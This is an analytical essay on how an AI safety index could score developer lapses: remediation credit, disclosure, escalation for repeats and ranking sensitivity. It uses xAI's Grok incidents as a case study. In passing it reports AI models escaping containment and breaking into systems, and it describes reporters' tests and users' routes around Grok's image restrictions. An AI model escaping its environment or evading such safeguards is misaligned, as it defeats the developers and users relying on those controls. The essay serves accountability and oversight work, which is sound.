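A grader who uses only discounts has to waive most of the penalty whenever exposure is unlikely. Doubling the penalty for concealment achieves the same effect with a much smaller discount, as long as exposure isn't very rare. If the chance of exposure is 10%, no sensible combination of discount and penalty works, and the solution is better detection.

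The multiplier should apply only if there is evidence that people at the company knew of the lapse and kept it quiet. Anthropic, for example, found out about its model's January 2026 attack only because it was going through old transcripts. If the grader treated every late disclosure as concealment, companies would have a reason to stop searching their records.

The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, which may hurt a company far more than a lower grade would. A developer probably won't reveal a lapse that could lead to prosecution just to earn a better AI safety grade. The grade may still influence the decision when a lapse is less serious, or help people inside a company who already want to publish.

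### A cap of 60%

Prosecutors and the EPA can waive an entire fine because they can separately take away what the company gained, but a grader can't. If a developer skips a month of testing and launches ahead of a rival, it keeps the customers it won, whatever its grade. The maximum credit for a remedy should therefore be well below 100%.

The following scheme has a cap of 60%. The figures are a judgement, and the reasoning behind them matters more than the exact split.

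| What earns credit | Maximum | When the company gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt disclosure | 20% | On publication |
| Root-cause analysis | 5% | When it covers the six points on the checklist |
| The fix | 15% | 5% when in force, 5% after a test, 5% after enough use without a recurrence |
| Independent review | 20% | 5% for each of the four questions answered |

Disclosure gets a large share because the grader can't judge anything else until the lapse is public. The analysis gets a small share because hospitals have produced thousands of such analyses with uncertain results. Training and new guidelines rank as weak actions, so a fix limited to these could earn at most a third of the 15%.

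With a starting penalty of 0.5 grade points, a company that took every remedial step would still lose 0.2. If that loss seems too small for an honest company, the grader can raise the starting penalty instead of cutting the credit. At 0.75 points, the same company would lose 0.3, while one that earned no credit would lose 0.75.

A cap has a drawback. A company that hides a lapse and is caught can still earn up to 40% credit for the analysis, the fix and the review. With full credit, it bears 60% of the penalty, compared with 40% if it had reported the lapse. If the chance of exposure is 50%, hiding carries an average penalty of only 30%, so the company does better by staying silent unless the grader multiplies the penalty for concealment by more than about 1.33.

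When people have died, it seems better to keep the same percentages and set a very high starting penalty than to lower the cap. Other developers most need to learn from the most serious lapses, and a developer can often hide its part in a death even when the death is public. There is still a case for a lower cap, since the EPA excludes violations that cause serious harm from its penalty reductions, and many readers would find a 60% discount on a death offensive.

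If the weight of a lapse starts to fall only when the remedy is complete, companies already benefit from acting quickly, because one that finishes six months sooner has a lower penalty at every later date. The penalty at any point is the starting penalty × (1 − credit) × the weight for age. If a grader set both a high credit and a short half-life, a lapse could almost vanish within a year or two. With a 12-month half-life and full credit, a penalty of 0.5 falls to 0.1 one year after the remedy.

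### Paying in stages and taking credit back

Awarding credit in stages prevents a company from earning all of it for a promise. OpenAI's network controls of August 2026, for example, failed 33 days after the company announced them. A grader that gave full credit on announcement would have rewarded OpenAI before the controls failed, and an edition with an evidence cutoff in early September would have published that credit. Under the scheme above, OpenAI could have earned at most 5% credit by that cutoff, and only for controls already in force.

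A company that does everything right may have to wait a year for its last 5%, and executives may not care much about a reward that distant. Staging also adds work for the grader, whose staff have to keep a list of open cases and return to each one. Nine companies with perhaps three open lapses each would mean 27 cases per edition, which seems manageable for an organisation that already compiles 37 indicators for each company.

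When the same safeguard fails again, the grader should take back the credit for the fix and for any review that found the fix was working. In the example, those credits are 15% and 10%, and removing them raises the remaining penalty for the first lapse from 0.2 to 0.325. The second lapse has its own penalty, increased by an escalation factor.

Taking back all the credit would punish the company for its earlier honesty, though it may seem fairer. The penalty for the first lapse would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so a company that noticed a second lapse would lose an extra 0.3 points by reporting it. If the company keeps its credit for disclosing the first lapse and explaining what happened, the extra loss is 0.125. The grader should remove disclosure credit only if the company turns out to have left out something important.

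Credit can also go out of date even if the lapse doesn't recur. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A grader could treat credit for a tested fix the same way. If a developer puts a much more capable model behind a barrier that it tested with an older one, the grader should suspend the 5% for the test until the developer repeats it. The loss is small and companies can avoid it by testing before the launch, though some will complain that they lost credit without doing anything wrong.

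### When someone else finds the lapse

All three US systems give less credit, or none, to a company that reports a lapse only when it is about to be exposed. Someone grading AI companies could give the full 20% if the company publishes the lapse first, and 10% if an outsider publishes first but the company confirms the lapse within 30 days and adds important facts. A company that denies a lapse, or fixes it without saying so, would get nothing.

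On these terms, Alibaba would earn the full 20% for writing up the ROME incident, and Anthropic would earn the same for its July 2026 disclosure of three break-ins. Outside researchers found DeepSeek's open database, and the company closed it without ever replying to them, so it would earn nothing.

Awarding credit by order of publication could push companies into publishing before they know what happened. To address a similar problem, the U.S. Sentencing Commission allows a company a reasonable period for an internal investigation before a delay disqualifies it from programme credit. The Justice Department requires a company that receives an internal whistleblower report to come forward as soon as is reasonably practicable, and within 120 days at the latest. A reasonable standard for a grader would be a short notice within days and a full account within a few months.

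If a company invites researchers to attack its systems and they find a lapse, the discovery should count as the company's own, or companies will stop inviting them. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect researchers and auditors from legal action over good-faith work if they follow established practice. The safe harbours would give the developer no immunity. A developer that threatens a researcher for reporting a lapse should get no credit for disclosing that lapse.

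The second kind is disclosure that the law already requires. The Justice Department doesn't treat a report as voluntary if the company had a prior duty to make it to the department. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, so a grader who followed this rule strictly would give those filings no credit. But the filings need not become public, so a grader could reasonably give no credit for the filing but some for telling the public.

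### Separate scores for the lapse and the response

Even with a good formula, readers can't tell from the final penalty alone how serious the lapse was or how well the company responded. A penalty of 0.2 could mean a small lapse with no response or a large one with an excellent response. Publishing separate scores for the lapse and the response, much as RepRisk publishes a company's peak score beside its current one, would let readers distinguish these cases and disagree with the grader's choice of cap.

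In two cases from the Future of Life Institute's sheets, the separate scores look quite different from a single grade. ROME's lapse score would be low because nobody reported any harm. Alibaba would earn 20% for disclosure but nothing yet for analysis, repair or review. The Tumbler Ridge shooting's lapse score would be among the highest in the index. OpenAI's new criteria for police referrals would earn the first 5% for a fix in force, and more if outsiders could check the referrals.

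Using two scores also has drawbacks. Companies will quote whichever is better, and a ranking still requires a single number. Reviewers would also have to score the response without being influenced by the severity of the harm, which is hard when eight people have died. Having different reviewers score each part would help, but it would require a larger panel.

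## Why repeated lapses of one kind should cost more

When a repaired safeguard fails again, the grader takes back the credit for the first repair and also penalizes the second lapse. Competition and workplace regulators would raise that penalty because they had caught the company before. A grader who wants to do the same has to decide which lapses are of the same kind and how much to raise the penalty for the later one.

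### Outcome, cause or safeguard

Suppose a developer leaks user data twice, first because an engineer left a database open to the internet, and later because a hacker stole an employee's password. If the grader classifies lapses by outcome, the second leak is a repeat, because user data was exposed both times. If the grader classifies them by cause, it is a new lapse. If the grader classifies them by failed safeguard, the second leak is a repeat if the same safeguard failed both times, for example if the company had an alarm for unusually large downloads that didn't go off for either leak.

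Lapses can be matched by their outcomes, their causes or the safeguards that failed. Outcomes are the easiest to observe, but a similar outcome is weak evidence that the first repair was bad. A company that leaked data through an open database can close it for good and still leak data later through a lost password. Causes are better for prediction, but the company usually supplies them, and if it describes each one narrowly enough, no two lapses will ever match. Safeguards are harder to redefine afterwards, particularly when the company promised to strengthen one after the first lapse.

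These are reasons to count a lapse as a recurrence only when it shares a cause or failed safeguard with an earlier one, and to treat a similar outcome only as a reason to look for that link. xAI's chatbot Grok is a hard test for this definition, because its lapses look alike at first but quite different when examined closely.

### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X, often when users had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process.

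xAI promised three fixes, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did publish the prompts. Outsiders had no way to check the other two.

xAI had given much the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) also reported that Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May edit was responsible.

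### July 2025: old instructions return

Less than eight weeks after xAI announced those fixes, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI's first response, on 8 July, was to delete posts and "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. The next day Elon Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

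xAI later explained more fully that a code update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, and that the update stayed live for 16 hours. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new prompt (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). It called the update the root cause and said it was "independent of the underlying language model" (The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*).

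Musk seemed less sure about the model. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*). He may have been describing Grok's general tendencies rather than its behaviour in those 16 hours. But each of the three explanations calls for a different repair: make Grok harder to manipulate, control changes to its code, or retrain the model. xAI made the second repair, and Musk promised the third.

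### January 2026: sexualised images

In summer 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the turn of the year, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children.

xAI first blamed the users. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left the standalone Grok app open to everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and said they applied to paying users too (DW).

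Nine reporters then tested the new limits for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and each other clothed and asked Grok to put them in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the person had not agreed or was especially vulnerable. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results.

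| | 14 to 16 January | 27 to 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The first round began on the day of the announcement, so a few of its prompts may have reached Grok before the change took full effect. The second round doesn't have this problem. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement, because a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if xAI had changed nothing. xAI did not answer questions about what it had changed between the rounds.

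The fix stopped Grok's public account on X from producing the same flood of images. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical prompts that the reporters tried, so a much better safeguard was clearly possible.

On 19 January, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that users could get round the limits through Grok's own website or Grok Imagine, its image and video tool (Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). The group also found nudity or sexual activity in most of the 2,000 conversations it analysed. That is weaker evidence against the fix, because xAI had restricted images of real people, not adult content in general. Grok refused a journalist's single test prompt on 20 January.

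xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has since added further restrictions in Britain. In October 2026 the communications regulator Ofcom reported that the company had blocked pornographic images for users with UK internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom gave no test results for these blocks, and it had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. An investigation by the European Commission was also still open in December, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

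### One lapse or three

The number of repeats in this record depends on the definition.

| Definition of "the same kind" | Lapses that belong together | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow outcome, such as antisemitic posts | None | 0 |
| Broad outcome: harmful content from Grok on X | All three | 2 |
| Cause, as xAI described it | None | 0 |
| Failed safeguard: control over changes to Grok's instructions | May and July | 1 |
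| Broad cause: too little work on safety | All three | 2 |

A useful test for recurrence is whether a sound fix for the earlier lapse would probably have prevented the later one. By that test, Grok's July lapse was a recurrence of the one in May, when unreviewed instructions reached the live chatbot. A sound fix would have covered every route by which instructions could get there, including code updates, so it would probably have caught the old instructions in July. Even if it had missed them, a team watching Grok's answers around the clock should have noticed praise for Hitler in much less than 16 hours.

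xAI could object that in May somebody broke its rules, while in July a routine update went wrong. That is a real difference in cause. But the company had promised after May to control what went into Grok's prompt and to monitor what came out, and in July it failed at both. The same reasoning made OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026 a recurrence.

The January images fail the test because perfect control over Grok's instructions would not have stopped them. Users asked for the images and the product supplied them, without anyone needing to change the instructions. The July ban on hate speech might have helped if xAI had extended it to images, but a reasonable investigator in July would not have been looking at photo editing.

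The best argument for grouping all three is that xAI may have had hardly anyone working on safety. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She also found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under EU law assessed Grok. If the press reports are right, understaffing contributed to every lapse on the list.

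The images still should not count as a second repeat on that basis. Almost any two lapses at a company have something in common, such as haste or a small budget, if they are described broadly enough. A grader can already mark down an understaffed safety team under governance, so applying the escalation factor as well would penalise the same fault twice. The record therefore contains one lapse that happened twice and another that happened once. The February incident looks like an earlier failure of the same control, but nobody reported serious harm from it, so it is better treated as a missed warning than as a lapse.

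The January tests do not count as a recurrence either. A lapse can recur only after it has been completely fixed, and there were still ways around xAI's fix two weeks after the announcement. The fix should earn no credit, and the lapse should keep its full weight until xAI closes off those workarounds.

The Future of Life Institute's latest incident sheet omits the two lapses of 2025, so reviewers who relied on it would see a company with one incident and no repeats.

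### How much a recurrence reveals

A recurrence is evidence that the fix was bad, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated. Suppose a grader gives a new fix a 50% chance of being sound. Over the next year, the lapse has a 10% chance of recurring if the fix is sound and a 60% chance if it is not. (These figures are assumptions.) If the lapse recurs, the chance that the fix was sound is

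0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%.

A year without a recurrence moves the estimate much less, from 50% to 69%, because a bad fix would also go a year without one 40% of the time.

A grader who only wants to predict lapses can use the same figures to roughly estimate the escalation factor. Before the recurrence, the chance of a lapse in the coming year was 35%. Afterwards, if the company leaves the fix as it is, the chance is 53%, or about 1.5 times as high.

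When the company announces a second fix, as it usually does, the grader should put the chance that it is sound below 50%, because the failure of the first fix is also evidence about the people who make the fixes. Suppose half of all companies are careful, with 80% of their fixes sound, and half are careless, with 20% sound. A recurrence is two and a half times as likely at a careless company as at a careful one, so one recurrence lowers the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 29%. Its next fix then has a 37% chance of being sound. If the lapse recurs again, the fix after that has a 28% chance.

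With a new fix in place, the predicted risk is about 41% after the first recurrence and 46% after the second, compared with 35% at the start. That supports factors of only about 1.2 and 1.3. Prediction alone therefore justifies a modest increase that soon levels off, and a steeper one would need a different argument.

### Whether rising penalties deter

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell offered such an argument in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (1998). In their model, people have two chances to break the law. If the penalty is higher for someone with a record, being caught the first time brings both a fine and the prospect of a higher penalty for any later offence, which helps to deter the first offence.

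Penalising repeated lapses more heavily is worthwhile only when the ordinary penalty is too low. If an offence does $1 million of harm and offenders are caught half the time, a $2 million fine already makes the expected fine equal to the harm, so increasing it for repeat offenders adds nothing useful. AI safety grades are far weaker penalties than that, because a grader can't take away what a developer gained from a lapse.

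Winand Emons, another economist, reached nearly the opposite result in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (2003). In his model, offenders have limited wealth, so a larger fine for the second offence leaves less money to pay the first. An authority that wants to deter crime with as little policing as possible should then put the whole penalty on the first offence.

Far more offenders get caught once than twice. Suppose a company is considering two lapses, each with a 20% chance of coming to light, and it can lose at most one grade point in total.

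| Penalty for first lapse caught | Penalty for second lapse caught | Expected loss from two lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

The rising schedule looks toughest on repeat offenders and deters least, because the company has only a 4% chance of being caught twice.

A safety grade has a limit like the one Emons assumes, since nothing is lower than an F. xAI got an F in Current Harms in each of the index's last two editions, so a higher penalty for a repeated lapse could not have lowered its grade there. If graders want higher penalties for repeated lapses to affect the worst performers, they have to publish the penalty separately from the letter grade.

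But the falling schedule has a weakness outside the model. A company that has been caught once faces no further penalty, and a company that lapsed by accident has already received the full penalty. In *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (2007), Emons considered the case where even law-abiding people sometimes commit the offence by accident. Falling penalties were still best when the gain from the offence was small, but rising ones were best when it was large.

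AI developers resemble the second case more. Most of their lapses seem to be accidents, and the commercial gain from releasing a model a month early can be very large. That makes some escalation reasonable, though the models cover fines for individuals and don't specify how steep the escalation should be. The clearest practical lesson from Emons is that a grader should not reduce the first penalty just so the second can be heavier.

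### Escalation in law

Legislators and regulators have settled on very different increases.

| Rule | What makes a violation a repeat | Look-back | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition fines, 2006 guidelines | The same or a similar infringement, after an authority has ruled on the earlier one | No fixed limit | Up to 100% of the basic amount for each earlier infringement |
| US workplace safety | A substantially similar hazard, after a final citation | Five years | Penalty multiplied by 2 to 10; legal maximum ten times as high |
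| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Any earlier violation of the Act | None stated | Maximum rises from $1 million to $3 million |

The European Commission often adds less than the full 100%. In 2008 it fined the French company Saint-Gobain for its part in a car-glass cartel and added 60% because of two earlier glass cartels. In 2014 the EU's General Court ruled that one of the earlier cartels did not count, because the Commission had addressed its decision on that cartel only to a subsidiary. It still counted the other, although the new cartel began nearly fourteen years after the Commission's decision on it. The court halved the increase to 30%, which cut the fine by €165 million, from €880 million to €715 million.

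The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a more mechanical system. Under its field manual, for a first repeat, inspectors multiply the ordinary penalty by 2 if the employer has up to 250 workers and by 5 if it has more. For a second repeat, they multiply it by 5 for the smaller employers and 10 for the larger ones. The maximum penalty set in January 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a repeated one. The five-year period for counting repeats runs from the final citation or the date by which the employer had to remove the hazard, whichever is later, so an employer can't wait out the period while the hazard is still there.

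The RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and Illinois chose the same amounts. The higher maximum appears to apply even if the two violations are unrelated, so a developer that filed an incident report after the deadline in 2027 could face the $3 million maximum for a false statement about something else in 2035.

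A grader should not copy that last feature, because an unrelated violation is weak evidence that a particular fix has failed. But under both the EU and OSHA rules, a later violation counts as a repeat only if somebody had already established the earlier one. That condition is worth copying, because otherwise the company may not have known that it had anything to fix. For a grader, it should be enough that the company acknowledged the lapse or a published finding identified it, and that the company then had time to fix it. xAI acknowledged the May lapse within days and had more than seven weeks before July. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models all took place before the company knew of any of them, so they would count as a cluster, with a high total penalty but no escalation.

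Multiplying the penalty by 1.5 for a second lapse of the same kind and by 2 for any later one seems reasonable. These factors are somewhat higher than prediction alone justifies, to allow for deterrence, and no higher than the EU's limit for a single earlier infringement. OSHA's tenfold increase would be too much for an AI grader. Inspectors can usually tell whether a second missing guardrail is like the first, but one could reasonably conclude that xAI's lapses in May and July were of different kinds, and a company's penalty shouldn't be ten times larger because of a judgement that close. Under the proposed factors, the penalty for the July posts would rise by half and the penalty for the January images would not rise.

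### Larger developers have more chances to fail

A company with a billion users will have more bad conversations than an equally careful one with a million, so a raw count of repeats penalises larger companies. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a large developer's fix has ten times as many chances to fail in a year. If these are independent, the probability of at least one recurrence rises from 10% to 65% with a sound fix, and from 60% to almost 100% with an unsound one. After a recurrence, the probability that the fix was sound is 39%, compared with 14% at the smaller company.

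If the large developer goes a year without a recurrence, its fix is almost certainly sound, whereas a small developer's clean year is far weaker evidence. Graders who correct for size should therefore be slower to condemn a big company for one repeat and slower to praise a small one for having none.

To correct for scale, lapses should be divided by the number of opportunities for that kind of lapse, which often isn't the number of users. For Grok's image filter, the opportunities are requests to edit a photograph. For control over Grok's instructions, they are changes to those instructions, which depend on how often engineers update the chatbot and hardly at all on how many people use it. xAI publishes its prompts, so outsiders can count some of those changes, though perhaps not ones like July's, which came in through other code. For containment, the opportunities are agent runs. Developers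 rarely publish any of these figures, and a grader could reasonably refuse to make the correction for a company that asks for it but won't disclose its figures.

If a company doubles its users and has the same number of lapses, its rate halves, even though it has harmed as many people as before. The correction for size should therefore apply only to the escalation factor, which is meant to capture what a repeat shows about the fix. The starting penalty should reflect the full harm. Size should also never bring the factor below 1, because large companies have more money to prevent lapses, which is presumably why OSHA's multipliers are higher for them.

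The objection is weak in xAI's case, because ChatGPT and Gemini have many more users than Grok and both refused the prompts that Grok accepted.

### Open developers have longer records

Suppose two developers each have five lapses of the same kind, but one publishes four of them and the other publishes one. The first looks like a habitual offender and the second like a company that made a single mistake. Escalation makes this worse because it multiplies the penalties of the company that disclosed more.

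Raising the penalty for repeat lapses also weakens the reward for disclosure. A company that reports a first lapse gets 20% off the penalty but creates a record that will increase the penalty for any later lapse of the same kind. If it expects a 30% chance that another such lapse will come to light, a factor of 2 adds an expected 30% of a full penalty, which is more than the disclosure credit. A factor of 1.5 adds an expected 15%, so disclosure still leaves the company slightly better off.

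The grader could enlarge that benefit by halving the increase for a repeat when the company itself disclosed both the earlier lapse and the repeat. The factor would then be 1.25 for a second lapse and 1.5 for later ones, and the expected addition in the example would fall to 7.5%. A repeat would still count more against the company than a first lapse, as it should, because a failed fix is equally bad news whoever reports it. The US Environmental Protection Agency refuses its usual reductions for recent repeats, but it depends much less than an AI grader does on what companies choose to reveal.

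The discount matters most for lapses that outsiders can't see, such as an agent that escapes from a test environment. When a public chatbot goes wrong, its users publish the evidence within minutes. xAI would get no discount for the July posts, because millions of people could read them before the company said anything. If a developer has never reported a hidden lapse, its entry for hidden lapses should read "unknown", not "none".

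## A worked example: how the rules change a ranking

A grader who has chosen a half-life, a cap on remediation credit and a set of escalation factors still has to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply them for each lapse and add up the results:

penalty = severity × escalation factor × time weight × (1 − remediation credit), summed over all lapses.

This formula is only an illustration, and no known grader uses it. The three developers are invented. Severity runs from 1 to 10, and the developer with the lowest total penalty ranks first.

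- Developer A had one severe lapse (10) 24 months ago and has done nothing to remedy it.
- Developer B had three minor lapses of one kind (3 each), 18, 9 and 2 months ago. It earned a credit of 0.3 for each, and the escalation factors are 1, 1.5 and 2.
- Developer C had one severe lapse (10) 4 months ago and earned a credit of 0.5, which outsiders verified.

With a half-life of 12 months, the arithmetic is as follows.

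| Lapse | Severity | Escalation factor | Time weight | 1 − credit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 24 months ago | 10 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 2.50 |
| B, 18 months ago | 3 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| B, 9 months ago | 3 | 1.5 | 0.595 | 0.7 | 1.87 |
| B, 2 months ago | 3 | 2 | 0.891 | 0.7 | 3.74 |
| C, 4 months ago | 10 | 1 | 0.794 | 0.5 | 3.97 |

The totals are about 2.5 for A, 6.4 for B and 4.0 for C. The developer that repaired nothing comes first, and the one with only minor lapses comes last.

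### Which judgements drive the order

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12-month half-life | 2.5 | 6.4 | 4.0 | A, C, B |
| 36-month half-life | 6.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 | C, A, B |
| No escalation | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | A, B, C |
| Only each developer's worst penalty counts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | A, B, C |
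| B's three lapses count as one, 2 months old | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | B, A, C |
| A's lapse keeps its full weight until A repairs it | 10.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | C, B, A |

A and C change places at a half-life of exactly 20 months. A's lapse is 20 months older than C's, so at that half-life A's extra age gives it a discount of half, the same as C's credit. If C's credit were only 0.3, A would stay ahead until the half-life reached about 39 months. Two graders who rank A and C differently may therefore be disagreeing about how much good conduct after a lapse should count compared with the passing of time.

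The last row has the largest effect on A, larger than the choice between 12 and 36 months. If a lapse starts to lose weight only when the developer completes a remedy, A's unrepaired lapse still carries a penalty of 10 after two years, and A falls from first place to last. The order would be the same without a time discount for B or C, whose penalties would then be 9.45 and 5.

B's rank depends mostly on how the grader counts its lapses. If B never properly fixed the first fault, a grader could reasonably treat all three events as one continuing lapse, which would move B from last place to first. FMCSA, the US trucking regulator, faced a similar problem when inspectors cited a company several times for one underlying fault. It decided to sort more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups, because whether inspectors had found a problem mattered more than how many ways they had documented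 it. That rule covers several citations from a single inspection, whereas B's lapses happened months apart. B had two chances to fix the fault, so it seems fairer to count all three.

The severity scores are also judgements. If the other original assumptions stay the same, C falls behind B when a severe lapse scores more than about 16 and a minor one still scores 3. The right scores depend partly on what the grade is for. A US National Academies panel that reviewed the truck system noted that a formula meant to predict crashes should give more weight to past crashes, while one meant to prevent them could draw on a broader range of violations that show a lack of emphasis on safety. By that reasoning, B's minor lapses deserve more weight in a grade meant to encourage careful habits than in one meant only to predict disasters.

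A factor can also influence the result more or less than the designers intended. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, 2011) reported important discrepancies, in most indices of this kind, between the stated weights and the actual importance of each component. The example has the same problem. With a 12-month half-life, the largest time weight is 3.6 times the smallest, while the highest severity score is only 3.3 times the lowest, so age matters slightly more than severity, which nobody intended. With a 36-month half-life, the largest time weight is only 1.5 times the smallest, and severity matters much more.

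### How the trucking formula would treat them

The closest formula in use is probably the one for truck and bus companies. In the version that the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) describes, the agency gave each violation a severity from 1 to 10, multiplied it by a time weight of 3, 2 or 1, and added up the results. It then divided the total by a measure of exposure, such as the number of inspections or vehicles. The formula had no escalation factor or remediation credit. The agency has since simplified the severity scale.

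With those time weights scaled to a maximum of 1, the penalties would be 3.3 for A, 7.0 for B and 5.0 for C, the same order as with a 12-month half-life. But A's lapse is on the last day of the two-year window, so a day later A's penalty would be zero.

To avoid scoring companies on too little evidence, the agency also required at least two crashes in two years before it scored a company's crash record. A and C, with one lapse each, would have had no score under such a rule. In 2014–2015, only 38% of active companies had enough data for a score in any category, but they accounted for 92% of the crashes. An AI grader could not reasonably leave out a developer whose only lapse killed several people, but it should say when a score depends on a single event.

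### Testing the assumptions together

The standard guide to this kind of problem is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends two tests. An uncertainty analysis measures how much the ranks change when the assumptions change, and a sensitivity analysis identifies which assumptions cause those changes.

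The handbook applies both tests to an index of countries' technological achievement, recalculating the ranks of 23 countries many times. Each time, a computer randomly chose how to put the indicators on a common scale, whether to leave one out, how to combine them, and which of 20 experts' weights to use. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. The method of combining indicators had the largest effect by itself, and countries in the middle of the table moved the most. South Korea, for example, came fifth with an ordinary average of the indicators and sixteenth with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven performance.

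About half of the variation in the average shift came from combinations of choices, so changing one assumption at a time would not have revealed it. To see this with the three developers, suppose a grader considers half-lives of 12, 24 and 36 months, scores of 6, 10 and 15 for a severe lapse, and either no escalation, full escalation, or the halved increase for lapses that a developer discloses itself. These options give 27 combinations.

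| Developer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| C | 14 | 10 | 3 |

Every developer comes first in some combinations and last in others. B comes first only when all three assumptions are changed, so a grader who changed them one at a time would conclude that B could never come first.

These counts are not probabilities. C does well partly because two of the three half-lives are longer than 20 months. If the grader had tested 6, 12 and 18 months instead, A would have beaten C every time. The test also can't correct a mistake that all 27 versions share, such as letting A's unrepaired lapse lose weight. The OECD warns that robustness alone does not make an index sensible, and that the main challenge is to define properly what the index measures.

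Luzzati and Gucciardi go further in *A non-simplistic approach to composite indicators and rankings*, arguing that a ranking should come from many versions of an index instead of one. Here that would put C first, with an average place of 1.6, followed by A at 1.9 and B at 2.5. This avoids relying on one arbitrary half-life, but it gives equal influence to versions the grader may consider wrong. A better approach is to publish the ranking under the grader's preferred assumptions and show the range beside it.

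### Publishing the range

A's published entry could be as short as this: "A ranks first of three, with a range of first to third. It falls behind C if the half-life exceeds 20 months, and falls to last if unrepaired lapses keep their full weight." Readers who think unrepaired lapses should never fade would then know to rank A last.

When two developers' ranges overlap a lot, the grader could put them in the same band. The trucking agency ranks companies because it can carry out only a limited number of interventions and has to decide where to start. AI safety graders have no such constraint, so they don't need to rank one developer above another when the evidence doesn't show a difference.

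In its latest index, the Future of Life Institute ranked Z.ai fifth with 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. If four experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by 0.3 points, the company's average across the six domains rises by 0.3/4/6, or about 0.01. So one expert grading one domain slightly differently could have reversed the order. The institute could show how close such results are by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without naming the experts.

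An outside body could also run the tests. The JRC (2017) checked Oxfam and Development Finance International's 2017 index of countries' commitment to reducing inequality, and added confidence intervals to the ranks. It had also assessed an earlier version, and the two organisations used its suggestions in the final one. A non-profit that campaigns on the subject it grades has a particular reason to want such a check.

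### A fixed formula or expert discretion

The main advantage of a formula is that a company can predict its penalty. C can calculate that its remedy reduced its penalty from 7.9 to 4.0. A can calculate that the same remedy would now take only 1.25 points off its penalty, down from 5 when the lapse was new. That is a flaw, because A has less reason to repair the fault as time passes, but outsiders can find it and complain. Nobody can check an expert's unstated weights in the same way. The National Academies and others have scrutinized the trucking formula this way.

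A formula is less consistent than it looks, though. Someone still has to decide whether a lapse scores 10, whether three lapses are of one kind, and whether a remedy halves the score. Two graders could use the same formula and still score xAI's lapses of May and July 2025 differently. The precise result can also make a value judgement look like a measurement. In a set of slides, Saltelli quotes a complaint from the Stiglitz report, a study of how to measure economic performance, that index builders often state their weights openly but seldom justify what those weights imply.

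Discretion works better when the formula leaves out relevant facts. A's lapse might be unrepaired because A ignored it, or because A withdrew the product and had nothing left to repair. Any sensible reviewer would distinguish between these cases, but the formula treats them the same.

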